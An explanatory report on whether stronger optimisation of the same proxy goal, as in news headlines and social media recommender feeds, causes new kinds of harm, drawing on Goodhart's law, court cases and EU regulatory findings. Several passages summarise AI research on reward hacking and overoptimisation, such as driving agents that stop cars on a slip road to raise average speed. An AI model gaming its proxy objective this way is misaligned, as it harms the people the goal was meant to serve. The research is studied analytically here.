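# Whether Stronger Optimisation of the Same Goal Causes New Kinds of Harm

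## What "more optimisation" and "a new kind of side effect" mean

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores highest on some measure. A shopkeeper who tries two prices and keeps the more profitable one is optimising, and so is a retailer whose software tries thousands of prices a day. Many disputes about new technology are about whether a difference like this is only one of degree. The makers of a new system tend to stress that it serves the same purpose as its predecessor, only better. Critics answer that a purpose can be harmless when people pursue it weakly but cause a different kind of harm when a machine pursues it strongly. Social media feeds are the most familiar case, but the same question arises for AI systems, pricing software and fishing fleets.

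It is hard to judge between the two sides without knowing what "more optimisation" is an increase in and what makes a side effect new rather than bigger.

### An editor, a website and a feed

Suppose a newspaper editor has three candidate headlines for tomorrow's lead story and picks the one likely to sell the most copies. The editor's *objective*, meaning the quantity a method works to increase, is sales. But sales are not quite the point. The *intended goal*, meaning what the people who set the objective, or the people it affects, actually want, is something like a public that reads the news and finds it worth reading. Nobody can count that by the next morning, whereas anyone can count copies. Sales are therefore a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for an intended goal that is hard to measure. (The people in that definition may disagree. For an owner who wants only profit, sales come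 close to the real thing, while for the reader they remain a stand-in.)

A website's staff might write fifty headlines for the same story, show each one to a random share of visitors, and keep the one that draws the most clicks. The American publisher Upworthy worked much like this. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) collects 32,487 of its experiments, in which Upworthy showed random groups of viewers different pairings of headline and image and counted how many people clicked on each. Matias and colleagues later reported, in a correction, probable faults in the randomisation that may have affected 22 per cent of the tests, which could make comparisons based on those clicks less exact.

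A social media feed goes further by picking from thousands of items separately for each reader, and picking again whenever the reader comes back.

*Optimisation power* is how far a method can push the objective up, through wider search, more data, more computation or finer control. The feed has more of it than the editor. People worry about *side effects*, which are changes in something they care about that the objective does not count. For example, if the best-selling headline is unfair to the person it describes, the sales figures will not show it.

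The three methods share at most an intended goal, because the objective changed from sales to clicks to whatever metric the feed uses. A clean comparison would hold the objective fixed and increase only the optimisation power. Researchers can do this with AI models in a laboratory, but it seldom happens in history.

The software behind a feed, called a *recommender system*, predicts how each user will respond to each item and ranks the items accordingly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the steps in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A quick first pass cuts everything available down to a few hundred candidates. A model then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each one, based mostly on how similar users responded to similar items. The system combines these estimates into one score. Facebook's version from 2018 was a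 weighted sum of the probabilities of each kind of interaction, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. YouTube's score is the expected watch time. Items appear roughly in order of score, after adjustments that, for instance, stop one poster from filling the screen. The system then uses the user's responses to make later predictions.

Clicks, comments, shares and viewing time are together called *engagement*, which is also a proxy. A platform's owners may care about revenue and returning users, but they have no good way to connect either to the choice of one post at one moment, whereas they can see a click immediately. Predictions of engagement are not very good for any one person, since users on most platforms engage with less than 1 per cent of the posts the system recommends. In Narayanan's view, the power of these systems shows in the aggregate.

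### Older warnings about targets

Such worries are much older than feeds. In a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton listed reasons why deliberate action brings results that nobody planned. They include ignorance, error, and what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", which is when people want the result they foresee so much that they do not consider what else will follow.

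*Goodhart's law* concerns the proxy itself. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to manage the quantity of money in order to control inflation, their real concern. Each bank chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it for control. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

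The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view in 1976 from evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, contractors paid according to pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to the actual test questions. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their target was set by weight and the smallest when it was set by number.

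In Campbell's cases, people distort a measure because someone will judge them by it. But a website that tests fifty headlines can go wrong without anyone cheating, just because it has searched through more options. The amount of searching a method does therefore matters.

### How to measure optimisation power

The obvious way to measure optimisation is to count the options searched, whether three headlines, fifty or thousands. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) similarly defines optimisation power as the range of policies an AI agent can effectively search. A policy is a rule that links what the agent observes to what it does. The researchers widened this range with larger neural networks, more training steps, finer control over actions and more accurate observations. For example, a driving program that can correct its course every millisecond has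 more policies to choose from than one that can do so every second. Facebook's feed gained finer control in a comparable way. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, engineers in 2010 decided by hand how much weight to give a photo relative to a text post. The later system learned from data that one user responds to photos and another to events.

These all measure input, which can be misleading. Fifty headlines that differ by a comma are hardly a wider search than three distinct ones, and a larger model, as Pan and colleagues point out, is not always more capable. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky 2008) proposes measuring the result instead. The measure is based on the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good by the objective as the one achieved. The number of times the whole must be halved to reach that fraction is the amount of optimisation in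 bits. If only one random headline in fifty would be at least as good as the one chosen, the choice represents log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

Commenters objected that the proposal doesn't account for the number of trials and depends mostly on the size of the space. For example, if the feed finds the best of 5,000 items for one reader, it scores about 12.3 bits. If it does this separately for a thousand readers, the combined result is one in 5,000 to the power of 1,000, or about 12,300 bits, even though no reader gets a better-chosen item. The smaller figure is surely the relevant one for a harm to one reader, but the larger one may be relevant for a harm to the whole readership.

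Research on language models mostly uses a different yardstick, *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here the two distributions are what a model would have produced before optimisation and what it produces afterwards, and zero means that nothing has changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied it to best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps the one it rates highest. That is much what the website does with its headlines. The formula, with natural logarithms, is

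KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat a budget of this divergence as "optimization effort" and prove a limit on what it can buy. If scores follow a bell curve, a divergence of K can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual spread of the scores. For the running example, if each method picks the best from a random set of options, the numbers are these:

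| Method | Options | Bits | KL divergence | Largest possible average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 3 | 1.6 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Website | 50 | 5.6 | 2.93 | 2.42 |
| Feed, for one reader | 5,000 | 12.3 | 7.52 | 3.88 |

Going from the website to the feed multiplies the number of options by a hundred but raises the possible gain by only about 60 per cent. Anyone who thinks the extra search causes a new kind of harm therefore needs to explain how such a modest rise in the score could cause it.

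KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts step by step towards higher scores, requires far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, and they warn against using it to compare different methods. A model can change a lot in ways that don't affect the score, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them by proxy score.

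*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser by how it behaves as its power, k, increases, without using a separate measure of optimisation. At zero power, every outcome keeps its starting probability. As power increases, the average score never falls, and as power grows without limit, nearly all the probability gathers on outcomes with scores close to the maximum. One optimiser that fits this definition multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

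The example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which makes four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. A faulty controller values the first three the same way but values the collision at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, a power of 1 raises the chance of a collision from 25 to 31 per cent. With the same objective, a power of 10 raises it to 70 per cent, and a power of 50 to more than 99 per cent.

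Within a single method, we can fairly safely say there is more optimisation when the method searches more options or moves further from where it started. For different methods, such as an editor and a feed, the best guide is probably how far each can raise the same objective, though none of these measures puts them on one exact scale.

### Four tests for a harm that is new in kind

"New in kind" has no settled meaning. As a working definition for this report, a harm is *new in kind* if it meets at least one of four tests.

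One test for a new kind of side effect is whether optimising the proxy further starts to harm the intended goal. Up to some point, readers are better served as clicks increase, but beyond it, getting more clicks makes readers worse off. YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012, when it switched to watch time because clickbait thumbnails had become widespread. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of reversal and found that as they optimised harder for a proxy, the score they cared about rose and later fell. A proxy that only brings smaller and smaller improvements does not meet this test.

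A harm also counts as a new kind if it comes from a strategy that weaker methods did not use. Pan and colleagues had neural networks control some of the cars in a simulation of traffic joining a motorway, with average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks used a different strategy and stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic flowing freely but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck there.

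Stronger optimisation may instead harm something that weaker methods left alone. The editor and the website both change the wording above a story, but everyone still gets the same story. A feed that chooses stories separately for each reader can eliminate the shared front page, which the other two methods left in place and which isn't part of any objective in the example. Whether readers lose much from this is a separate question.

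The remaining test is whether safeguards that used to work now fail. A night editor can read three headlines before they go to print, or even fifty if necessary, but nobody can read every pairing of item and reader in a feed. Cross and colleagues show how quickly a check can become inadequate as the number of options grows. Suppose inspectors approve a railway controller only if its values differ from people's on less than a certain fraction of the settings. With two switches, a limit of one in four is enough to rule out a disastrous controller. With twenty switches, there are more than a million settings and the limit has to be one in that number, which requires perfect agreement. This test is the most open to dispute, because a safeguard's success depends on the people who run it as well as on the optimiser.

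A harm that only grows in proportion meets none of the four. Suppose one headline in a hundred misleads its readers, both in print and online, and the website has ten times as many readers as the newspaper. Ten times as many people come away with a false belief, but they are misled in the same way as before, and a correction works just as well. Such a harm can be serious, even more serious than many that are new in kind. A harm that grows faster than the readership is not new in kind for that reason alone, though the faster growth is a good reason to look for a change of strategy or a failed safeguard. The *continuity argument* is the claim that a new technology has the same goal as its predecessors and so brings the same kinds of harm, at most in a different amount.

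## The argument that new platforms only do an old job better

In September 2020 Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former employees of technology companies accuse social media firms of manipulating their users for profit. Within four weeks, 38 million households had watched it. Facebook responded with a seven-point rebuttal, *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong*. The company wrote that it uses algorithms to improve people's experience "just like any dating app, Amazon, Uber" and many others, and that Netflix also uses one to decide who should see the film. It added that polarisation and populism existed long before Facebook.

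YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, made a similar comparison in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over harm to young users. He likened YouTube to Netflix and traditional television, and denied that it was social media.

Television and Netflix differ from YouTube in different ways. Commercial television, like YouTube, made its money by holding viewers' attention for advertisers, but it sent everyone the same schedule. Netflix picks titles separately for each viewer, but in 2020 it made its money from subscriptions, so its goal was not quite the same. Neither case shows what happens when a company chooses what to show each viewer in order to hold their attention for advertisers.

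### The argument in full

The continuity argument deserves a better statement than either company gave it. In its strongest form it runs roughly like this:

1. A social media feed has the same goal as newspapers, radio and television had: to hold people's attention and sell some of it to advertisers.
2. Those older media had side effects, such as sensational news, political bubbles and envy of celebrities, and societies coped with them.
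3. The feed differs from them in pursuing the goal more effectively.
4. Pursuing the same goal more effectively has the same kinds of side effects, at most in a different amount.
5. Therefore the feed's side effects are of familiar kinds, at most in a different amount.

Someone can accept all five lines and still think that feeds do serious damage. But if the argument is sound, dealing with that damage requires no new thinking, because whatever worked against the bad effects of television should work again if applied more strongly. It is also fair to ask critics of the argument to name a side effect that the older media did not have. Showing that engineers design feeds to grab attention is not enough, because editors and programme makers were trying to do that too.

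Facebook might reject the first line. Its rebuttal denied that its News Feed teams have an incentive to increase the time people spend, and cited a 2018 ranking change that cut use by 50 million hours a day. That is evidence against the claim that the company maximised time whatever the consequences. But Facebook still aimed to hold attention, because the new ranking also relied on predicted engagement, though of different kinds.

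### The same argument from outside the companies

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published a version of this argument in 2018 as part of a series, *Everything that's wrong with social media companies and big tech platforms*. The essay mainly criticises Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who leads the Center for Humane Technology. Harris had complained that a phone notification makes people think things they never meant to think. The essay answers that all communication does this, and that broadcasters have always adjusted their programmes to attract attention, which is why ratings services exist.

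The essay also discusses *The Hidden Persuaders*, Vance Packard's 1957 book about advertising. Packard described firms that no longer trusted what consumers said they wanted and used "motivational research" instead, which was supposed to find the unconscious desires behind what people bought. He also warned that the researchers might be exaggerating their powers. According to the essay, an advertising executive of 1957 would have found Harris's description of the Facebook feed entirely familiar.

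Part of this argument proves too much. If a medium is not new when all it does is put thoughts into people's heads, then no medium could ever be new. The essay also discusses Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, who had complained that the company's adverts have "unprecedented effectiveness". It treats this complaint as odd, because advertising has been central to commerce for centuries and better targeting is arguably a benefit, not a reason to call it a threat. This is the fourth line of the argument. The essay assumes, without giving a reason, that a more effective version of an accepted practice must be about as acceptable as the original. It does concede that social media may be causing or magnifying harms.

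Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the case more carefully in an interview with Harris, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Keiran Harris, 2020). Tabloids have sold sensational stories for hundreds of years. Television networks put a cliffhanger just before the adverts and vary the length of the break, so that viewers don't know when to come back. People compared themselves with celebrities long before Instagram, and in the 1970s some Americans said they knew nobody who had voted for Nixon. Wiblin worried that critics were comparing social media as it is with an ideal world in which people form their opinions through careful thought, and suggested that the right comparison is with what came before social media or what would exist without it.

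Those two baselines can lead to different conclusions. Nearly everything about a feed is new compared with the television of 1970, including strangers' ability to publish in it. An internet with websites and forums but no ranked feeds shares many more of a feed's features, so the differences that remain are closer to the effect of optimisation. Wiblin's second baseline is therefore more useful here, though harder to observe.

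### The record of past panics

A long history of alarms that now look silly supports the second line of the argument, that societies coped. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) recounts much of that history. Many parents today would be delighted if their child listened to radio plays, but radio once caused alarm. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

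In the eighteenth century, before radio, people blamed novels for reading addiction and immoral behaviour. After radio, critics turned to comic books. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in 1954 that comics contributed to the maladjustment of many children, and his work helped bring about legal restrictions on them. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games.

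Orben divides the cycle into four stages. The public begins to worry about a new technology. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look like protectors of children, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory from work on the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. Before they can get much further, a newer technology appears and people start worrying about that instead.

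This history is good evidence that public alarm is a poor sign of danger, since people have been alarmed about nearly everything. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, supports this view with its finding that personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. The researchers add that this finding should not necessarily allay fears about any particular new technology.

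The history of panics over new technology is weak evidence that the alarms were false. In Orben's account, a panic usually ends because a newer technology distracts everyone, and rarely because research has settled the matter. In the case of television, an American task force concluded that violence on television was a major contributor to violence in society, although an important earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Attention shifted elsewhere before anyone resolved the disagreement to general satisfaction. The debates over radio, comics and television ended without a result, so they don't show that these technologies were harmless.

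Orben thinks each new technology has more similarities than differences with its predecessors. But Orben also expects that someone will eventually invent a harmful one, and advises researchers to study the use that makes a technology unique instead of "screen time" in general. Critics would have to do something similar to answer the continuity argument.

*Social media and moral panics* puts social media in the same line of moral panics as penny dreadfuls, pinball machines, comic books and "video nasties", but argues that social media also makes panics of every sort more intense. If so, some of the alarm about social media is a side effect of social media itself, which was not true of the alarm about pinball.

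### What Harris said in reply

Harris agreed with Wiblin that critics have to separate what is really new from what only looks new. Harris gave several answers in the interview, and they vary widely in quality.

One of Harris's points was scale. Some 3 billion people use social media, which he put at about twice the following of Christianity, so a tiny design choice can add up to a big change. This is true and important, but it is a claim about amount. It would point to a new kind of harm only if the larger number of users also caused something else, and Harris did not say what that would be.

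Another argument was that text makes it easy to fake credibility. Someone ranting about a secret cabal on a live video call would convince few people, but the same claim looks respectable under the name of an invented local newspaper. That may well be true, but it is a separate issue from optimisation. Forged newspapers would be just as credible on a website with no ranking, and older media such as pamphlets were text too.

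When Wiblin raised moral panics, Harris replied that many of the old warnings had been right, including the warning that television would isolate people in their homes. This is a decent reason to take present warnings seriously, and it fits with how little the old panics settled. But it challenges only the second line of the continuity argument and does not address the fourth, because if feeds isolate people as television did, they do more of an old harm.

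Harris also described the platforms' predictive models as "voodoo dolls" that resemble each user more closely with every click, backed by more computing power each year. This point at least concerns optimisation, but the image is too strong, since the models are not very good at predicting any one person. The larger problem is that the argument's defenders already accept, in its third line, that the feed predicts better and is a better optimiser. They deny that this makes its side effects different.

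Harris made a stronger case on political advertising. A campaign that can choose its audience person by person can promise one thing to one voter and the opposite to another. Wiblin objected that people also shape what they say to suit the listener in ordinary conversation. Harris replied that a campaign can now do this to everyone at once without anybody noticing the contradiction. That answers the objection, because when a politician made a promise on television, opponents and reporters heard it too, and this was a safeguard. If targeting removes it, the harm is new in kind by the test of failed safeguards. Since 2018, however, Facebook has kept a public library of all the adverts running on its platform, and it stores the political ones for seven years. How far the library restores the safeguard depends on whether anyone looks, since reporters must now search for contradictions that rivals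 would once have heard for themselves.

Harris ranks the loss of a shared picture of the world among the worst harms. The film's phrase for it is "3 billion Truman Shows", after the story of a man who lives on a television set without knowing it. This is also an answer to the argument that new platforms only do an old job better, because newspapers and broadcasts left their audiences with something in common. But that answer depends on facts that the interview could not settle. People sorted themselves into like-minded circles before feeds existed, as the remark about Nixon shows, and a feed might narrow or widen what they see.

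In an exchange about conspiracy theories, Wiblin suggested that the internet alone might explain their spread, since people who believe that the moon is made of peanut butter could find each other through a website even if Facebook did not exist. Harris replied that someone who sets up a website must still get people to visit it, while Facebook recommended groups to people who had not gone looking for them. A new mother who joined a group about homemade baby food would get suggestions for anti-vaccine groups and, after joining one of those, for groups devoted to wilder theories. Harris cited Facebook's own research, leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to which its recommendations accounted for 64 per cent of joins to extremist groups.

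Here Harris used Wiblin's own baseline, an internet without the recommender, and named something that the recommender did and the websites didn't. Facebook wanted people to join more groups, and groups like these kept members coming back, so the recommender could increase the number of anti-vaccine campaigners without anyone at the company wanting that. The 64 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of those people would have found an extremist group anyway, and the figure doesn't show how many. Harris also acknowledged that the platforms had since greatly reduced such recommendations. But the reply has the right form, because it links a particular side effect to the optimisation rather than to the internet, text or the size of the audience.

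### The premise that nobody defends

Most of the dispute is about the fourth line, that pursuing the same goal harder has the same kinds of effects. Its defenders seldom state it, perhaps because it sounds obvious. A little notation makes its assumptions easier to see.

Let *x* be a way of running a medium, including what it shows, to whom and when. Let *A(x)* be the attention it wins and *H(x)* some harm that comes with it. Experience with newspapers and television tells us roughly what *H* was for the ways in which people ran newspapers and television. A stronger optimiser finds a new *x* where *A* is higher. The fact that everyone involved was trying to raise *A* tells us nothing about *H* at the new *x*. To predict it we need a further claim, that the harm depends only on how much attention the medium wins, so that

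*H(x) = g(A(x))*

for some function *g*. We also need *g* to go on behaving as it did before, at levels of attention that no earlier medium reached.

The argument is plausible for some harms, such as lost sleep. An hour spent on a feed at midnight takes as much sleep as an hour spent on a film, and a medium that takes up twice as many of those hours takes twice as much sleep. For other harms, the argument is plainly false. Two feeds might each hold a teenager's attention for an hour, one with football and the other with videos about extreme dieting, but they would not do the same harm.

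A defender could point out that radio was more gripping than print, and television more gripping than radio, yet each time the harms turned out to be recognisable. This gives some support to the premise that doing an old job better causes only familiar kinds of harm, but less than it seems to, because so few of the disputes about those media were ever settled. Also, none of those media chose content separately for each person or adjusted within seconds to what that person did, which is the change people are now arguing about.

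*But what kinds of puppets are we?* (Grace, 2020) is a short post that Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, wrote after watching the film. It starts close to the continuity argument but reaches a different conclusion. Grace distinguished two goals that a company might put great effort into. It might try to keep people looking at the screen, so that advertisers can pay for a chance to persuade them, or it might work directly on making people do what the advertiser wants. Grace called the results "distorted-looking" and "distorted-acting". The film seemed to warn of distorted acting, but social media companies mostly optimise for looking. Advertisers do the persuading, and Grace guessed that they do it much as they always have.

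So far this supports the defenders better than anything in Facebook's rebuttal, because the new machinery aims only at people's attention, and the part that aims at their opinions is old. But Grace then noticed that one way to keep people looking is to interest them in a subject with a great deal of material, or to upset them, which would change their opinions as a by-product. When an advertiser buys a change of opinion, somebody presumably wanted that change, whereas a by-product "could be any random thing, which might be terrible". Grace offered this as a possibility and wondered whether both sorts of optimisation would have such effects anyway. Still, it shows that the premise needs defending, because two systems can share a commercial goal and differ completely in what limits their side effects.

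Whether a harm counts as new also depends on how generally one describes it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) makes a continuity argument about AI. It recalls the privacy panics that greeted new technologies from portable cameras to drones, and argues that blackmail with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) poses no new ethical puzzle because it is deliberate deception to coerce someone. As a moral judgement this seems right, since nobody needs a new theory to know that blackmail is wrong. But deepfakes can defeat a defence that victims once had against a false accusation, which was to point out that no recording existed. If one describes harms only by the type of wrong they involve, almost no harm will ever count as new, and the continuity argument's conclusion becomes true by definition.

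### How the comparison fared in law

Courts and regulators have had to deal with these comparisons as well, though usually to answer a different question.

The US Supreme Court largely accepted the editor comparison in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate and arrange posts. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan likened the platforms' main feeds to newspapers, because choosing and arranging other people's speech is editorial work that the First Amendment protects. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. In a footnote, the majority set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without regard to any content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might be different for an algorithm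 that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like. The Court therefore accepted the comparison where staff apply editorial judgement and left it open for pure optimisation of engagement. The ruling also doesn't settle whether feeds cause harm, because it concerned who is speaking, and even fully protected newspapers can do harm.

*Google lawyer on YouTube* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes the opening statements in the Los Angeles trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old whom the court identified as KGM, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and blamed them for damage to her mental health. TikTok and Snap had already settled with her. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, compared the platforms to casinos and tobacco companies and showed jurors a message in which a Meta employee said Instagram was "like a drug". Meta's lawyer went through KGM's medical records and pointed to bullying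 and trouble at home. Google's lawyer, Li, told the jury that over five years she had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube, including 1 minute and 14 seconds on its endlessly scrolling short videos.

Both sides compared the platforms to something older, with YouTube choosing television and the plaintiff choosing the casino. Lanier did not need to show that the platforms had invented a new kind of harm, and he had good reason not to try, because jurors already know what addiction is.

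In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. Both companies appealed. Negligence means, roughly, that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure was a substantial cause of another person's injury. So the jurors, who had heard both sides, concluded that the platforms' conduct harmed this plaintiff, and their verdict is evidence that it did. The verdict also shows that resembling television is not a defence in itself, because a company can be careless with a familiar product.

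The verdict does not show that the harm was new in kind. A driver who speeds is negligent, even though the resulting injuries are ones that cars have always caused. If anything, victims of an unprecedented side effect might have a weaker case, because people are generally liable in negligence only for harm they could have foreseen, and harm that has happened before is easier to foresee. The jury also did not have to separate the ranking of videos from the endless scroll, the notifications or the companies' failure to warn. If the companies won an appeal on a point of law, that would not settle whether the harm was new in kind or only greater in degree either.

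A much larger case ended without a verdict in August 2026, when Meta settled with a group of states that had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of hiding the risks. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts the sum at up to $17 billion over ten years. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) and Deese's *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (2026) both give $17.1 billion, apparently a rounding difference. Deese counts 29 states, while News From The States counts 47, along with the District of Columbia and several territories. This may be because some states had sued in federal court and others in their own courts.

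Meta denies the allegations, and a settlement proves even less than a verdict because nobody rules on the facts. Under its terms, NPR reports, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent will be able to lift either. Meta will also hide the number of likes on minors' posts, ban cosmetic surgery filters for them and offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the daily limit will drop to one hour and Meta will pay more.

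The time limits resemble those many parents have set on television, and they make sense if the harm depends on hours of use. The unpersonalised feed is the only one of the deal's terms that weakens the optimisation itself, and young users have to choose it. On the whole, the deal fits the continuity argument better than the states' accusations do, but lawyers negotiate for terms the other side will accept, and those may not reflect anyone's theory of the harm.

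Other companies have also made deals, and more settlements followed in November. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that TikTok and its parent company ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million in another American case. That case was about children's privacy, so it has little bearing on what a stronger optimiser does.

European regulators have come closer to regulating the optimiser itself. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. It also describes TikTok's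 screen-time tools as easy to dismiss. In July, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) objected to the same four features on Meta's platforms and asked the company to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

Only the recommender is an optimiser in the strict sense. Infinite scroll would keep people scrolling even if posts were listed by date, and autoplay would start the next video even if it were picked at random. We therefore cannot tell from the February and July findings how much of the compulsive use comes from better selection and how much from removing places to stop. The companies reject the findings. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*), and Meta pointed to its special accounts for teenagers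 (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). The law blog post *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding "contestable".

A further preliminary finding against TikTok, on 6 November 2026, deals with the recommender alone. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (European Commission, 2026) raises the concern of "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more a user interacts with them. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that TikTok has a "not interested" button, but that in the Commission's view the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to what people say they want to see less of.

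This case has the strongest claim of all these to be a new kind of harm. A television viewer who found a programme upsetting could change the channel, and the broadcaster would not schedule more of the same for that person because of the minutes already watched. If the Commission is right, users can tell TikTok to stop showing them something and still get more of it, so an old safeguard has grown weaker and viewing time no longer reflects what the viewer wants. A TikTok spokesperson quoted in the Cybernews article *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and pointed to the direct control that users have over what they see. The Commission suggests, among other remedies, that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal altogether. This would change what the feed responds to, whereas a two-hour limit would only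 change how long people are exposed to it.

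## How harder selection on an imperfect measure goes wrong

Viewing time is only a rough guide to what viewers want, and nearly every proxy is similarly imperfect. The effect of extra optimisation is easiest to see in a model with only a set of options, a score for each, and software that picks the highest score. This leaves out most of what makes real feeds complicated, including advertisers and users who change their habits. Even in this model, more selection can help, stop helping or do damage, depending mostly on what the errors in the score look like.

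### The best of n options

Suppose each story that a feed could show has a *value*, meaning how worthwhile the reader would find it, and a proxy score given by

proxy = value + error

The error is whatever makes the proxy score too high or too low, such as a misleading headline that attracts clicks. Suppose value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The software draws n stories at random and shows the one with the highest proxy score.

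The winner is probably a good story, but its score probably also includes an error in its favour, since both raise a score. Because value and error vary equally here, each makes up half of the winning score on average. With ten stories, the top score averages 2.2 and the value of that story averages 1.1. With a thousand stories, the average value is about 2.3, and with a million, about 3.4.

Gao and colleagues prove the general rule. If value and error have averages of zero and both follow bell curves, then

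expected value = proxy × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A noisier measure wastes more of the selection, but a higher score always means a higher expected value. Anyone who takes the scores at face value will be more and more disappointed, since the gap between score and value grows from 1.1 to 3.4. The reader still gets a better story every time the software searches more widely, so this case contains no new kind of harm.

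### Errors with a heavy tail

The next example keeps the value as it was and changes only the error, which now follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to keep its standard deviation at 1. This distribution's curve looks much like a bell but produces more extreme values. An error above 6 is only about seven times rarer than an error above 3, compared with more than a million times rarer under the normal curve.

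| Options (n) | Top score, normal errors | Value of the winner, normal errors | Value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the top-scoring story out of a hundred is still a good choice, but the top-scoring story out of a million is hardly better than one picked at random. The most valuable of a million stories has a value of about 4.9, while the top score is typically around 70. No story is valuable enough to explain that score, so nearly all of it must be error. Since an error of 70 is almost as likely as an error of 68, we can infer almost nothing about the story's value from its score.

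The two kinds of error have the same average and the same spread, so the correlation between proxy and value is about 0.71 in both cases. A company that checked its proxy by calculating this correlation, or by testing it on batches of ten stories, would not notice the difference.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. If the error has a heavy tail and the value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value falls back to the average without selection as the required score rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. Both results assume that error and value are independent, which the researchers think is probably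 false in practice.

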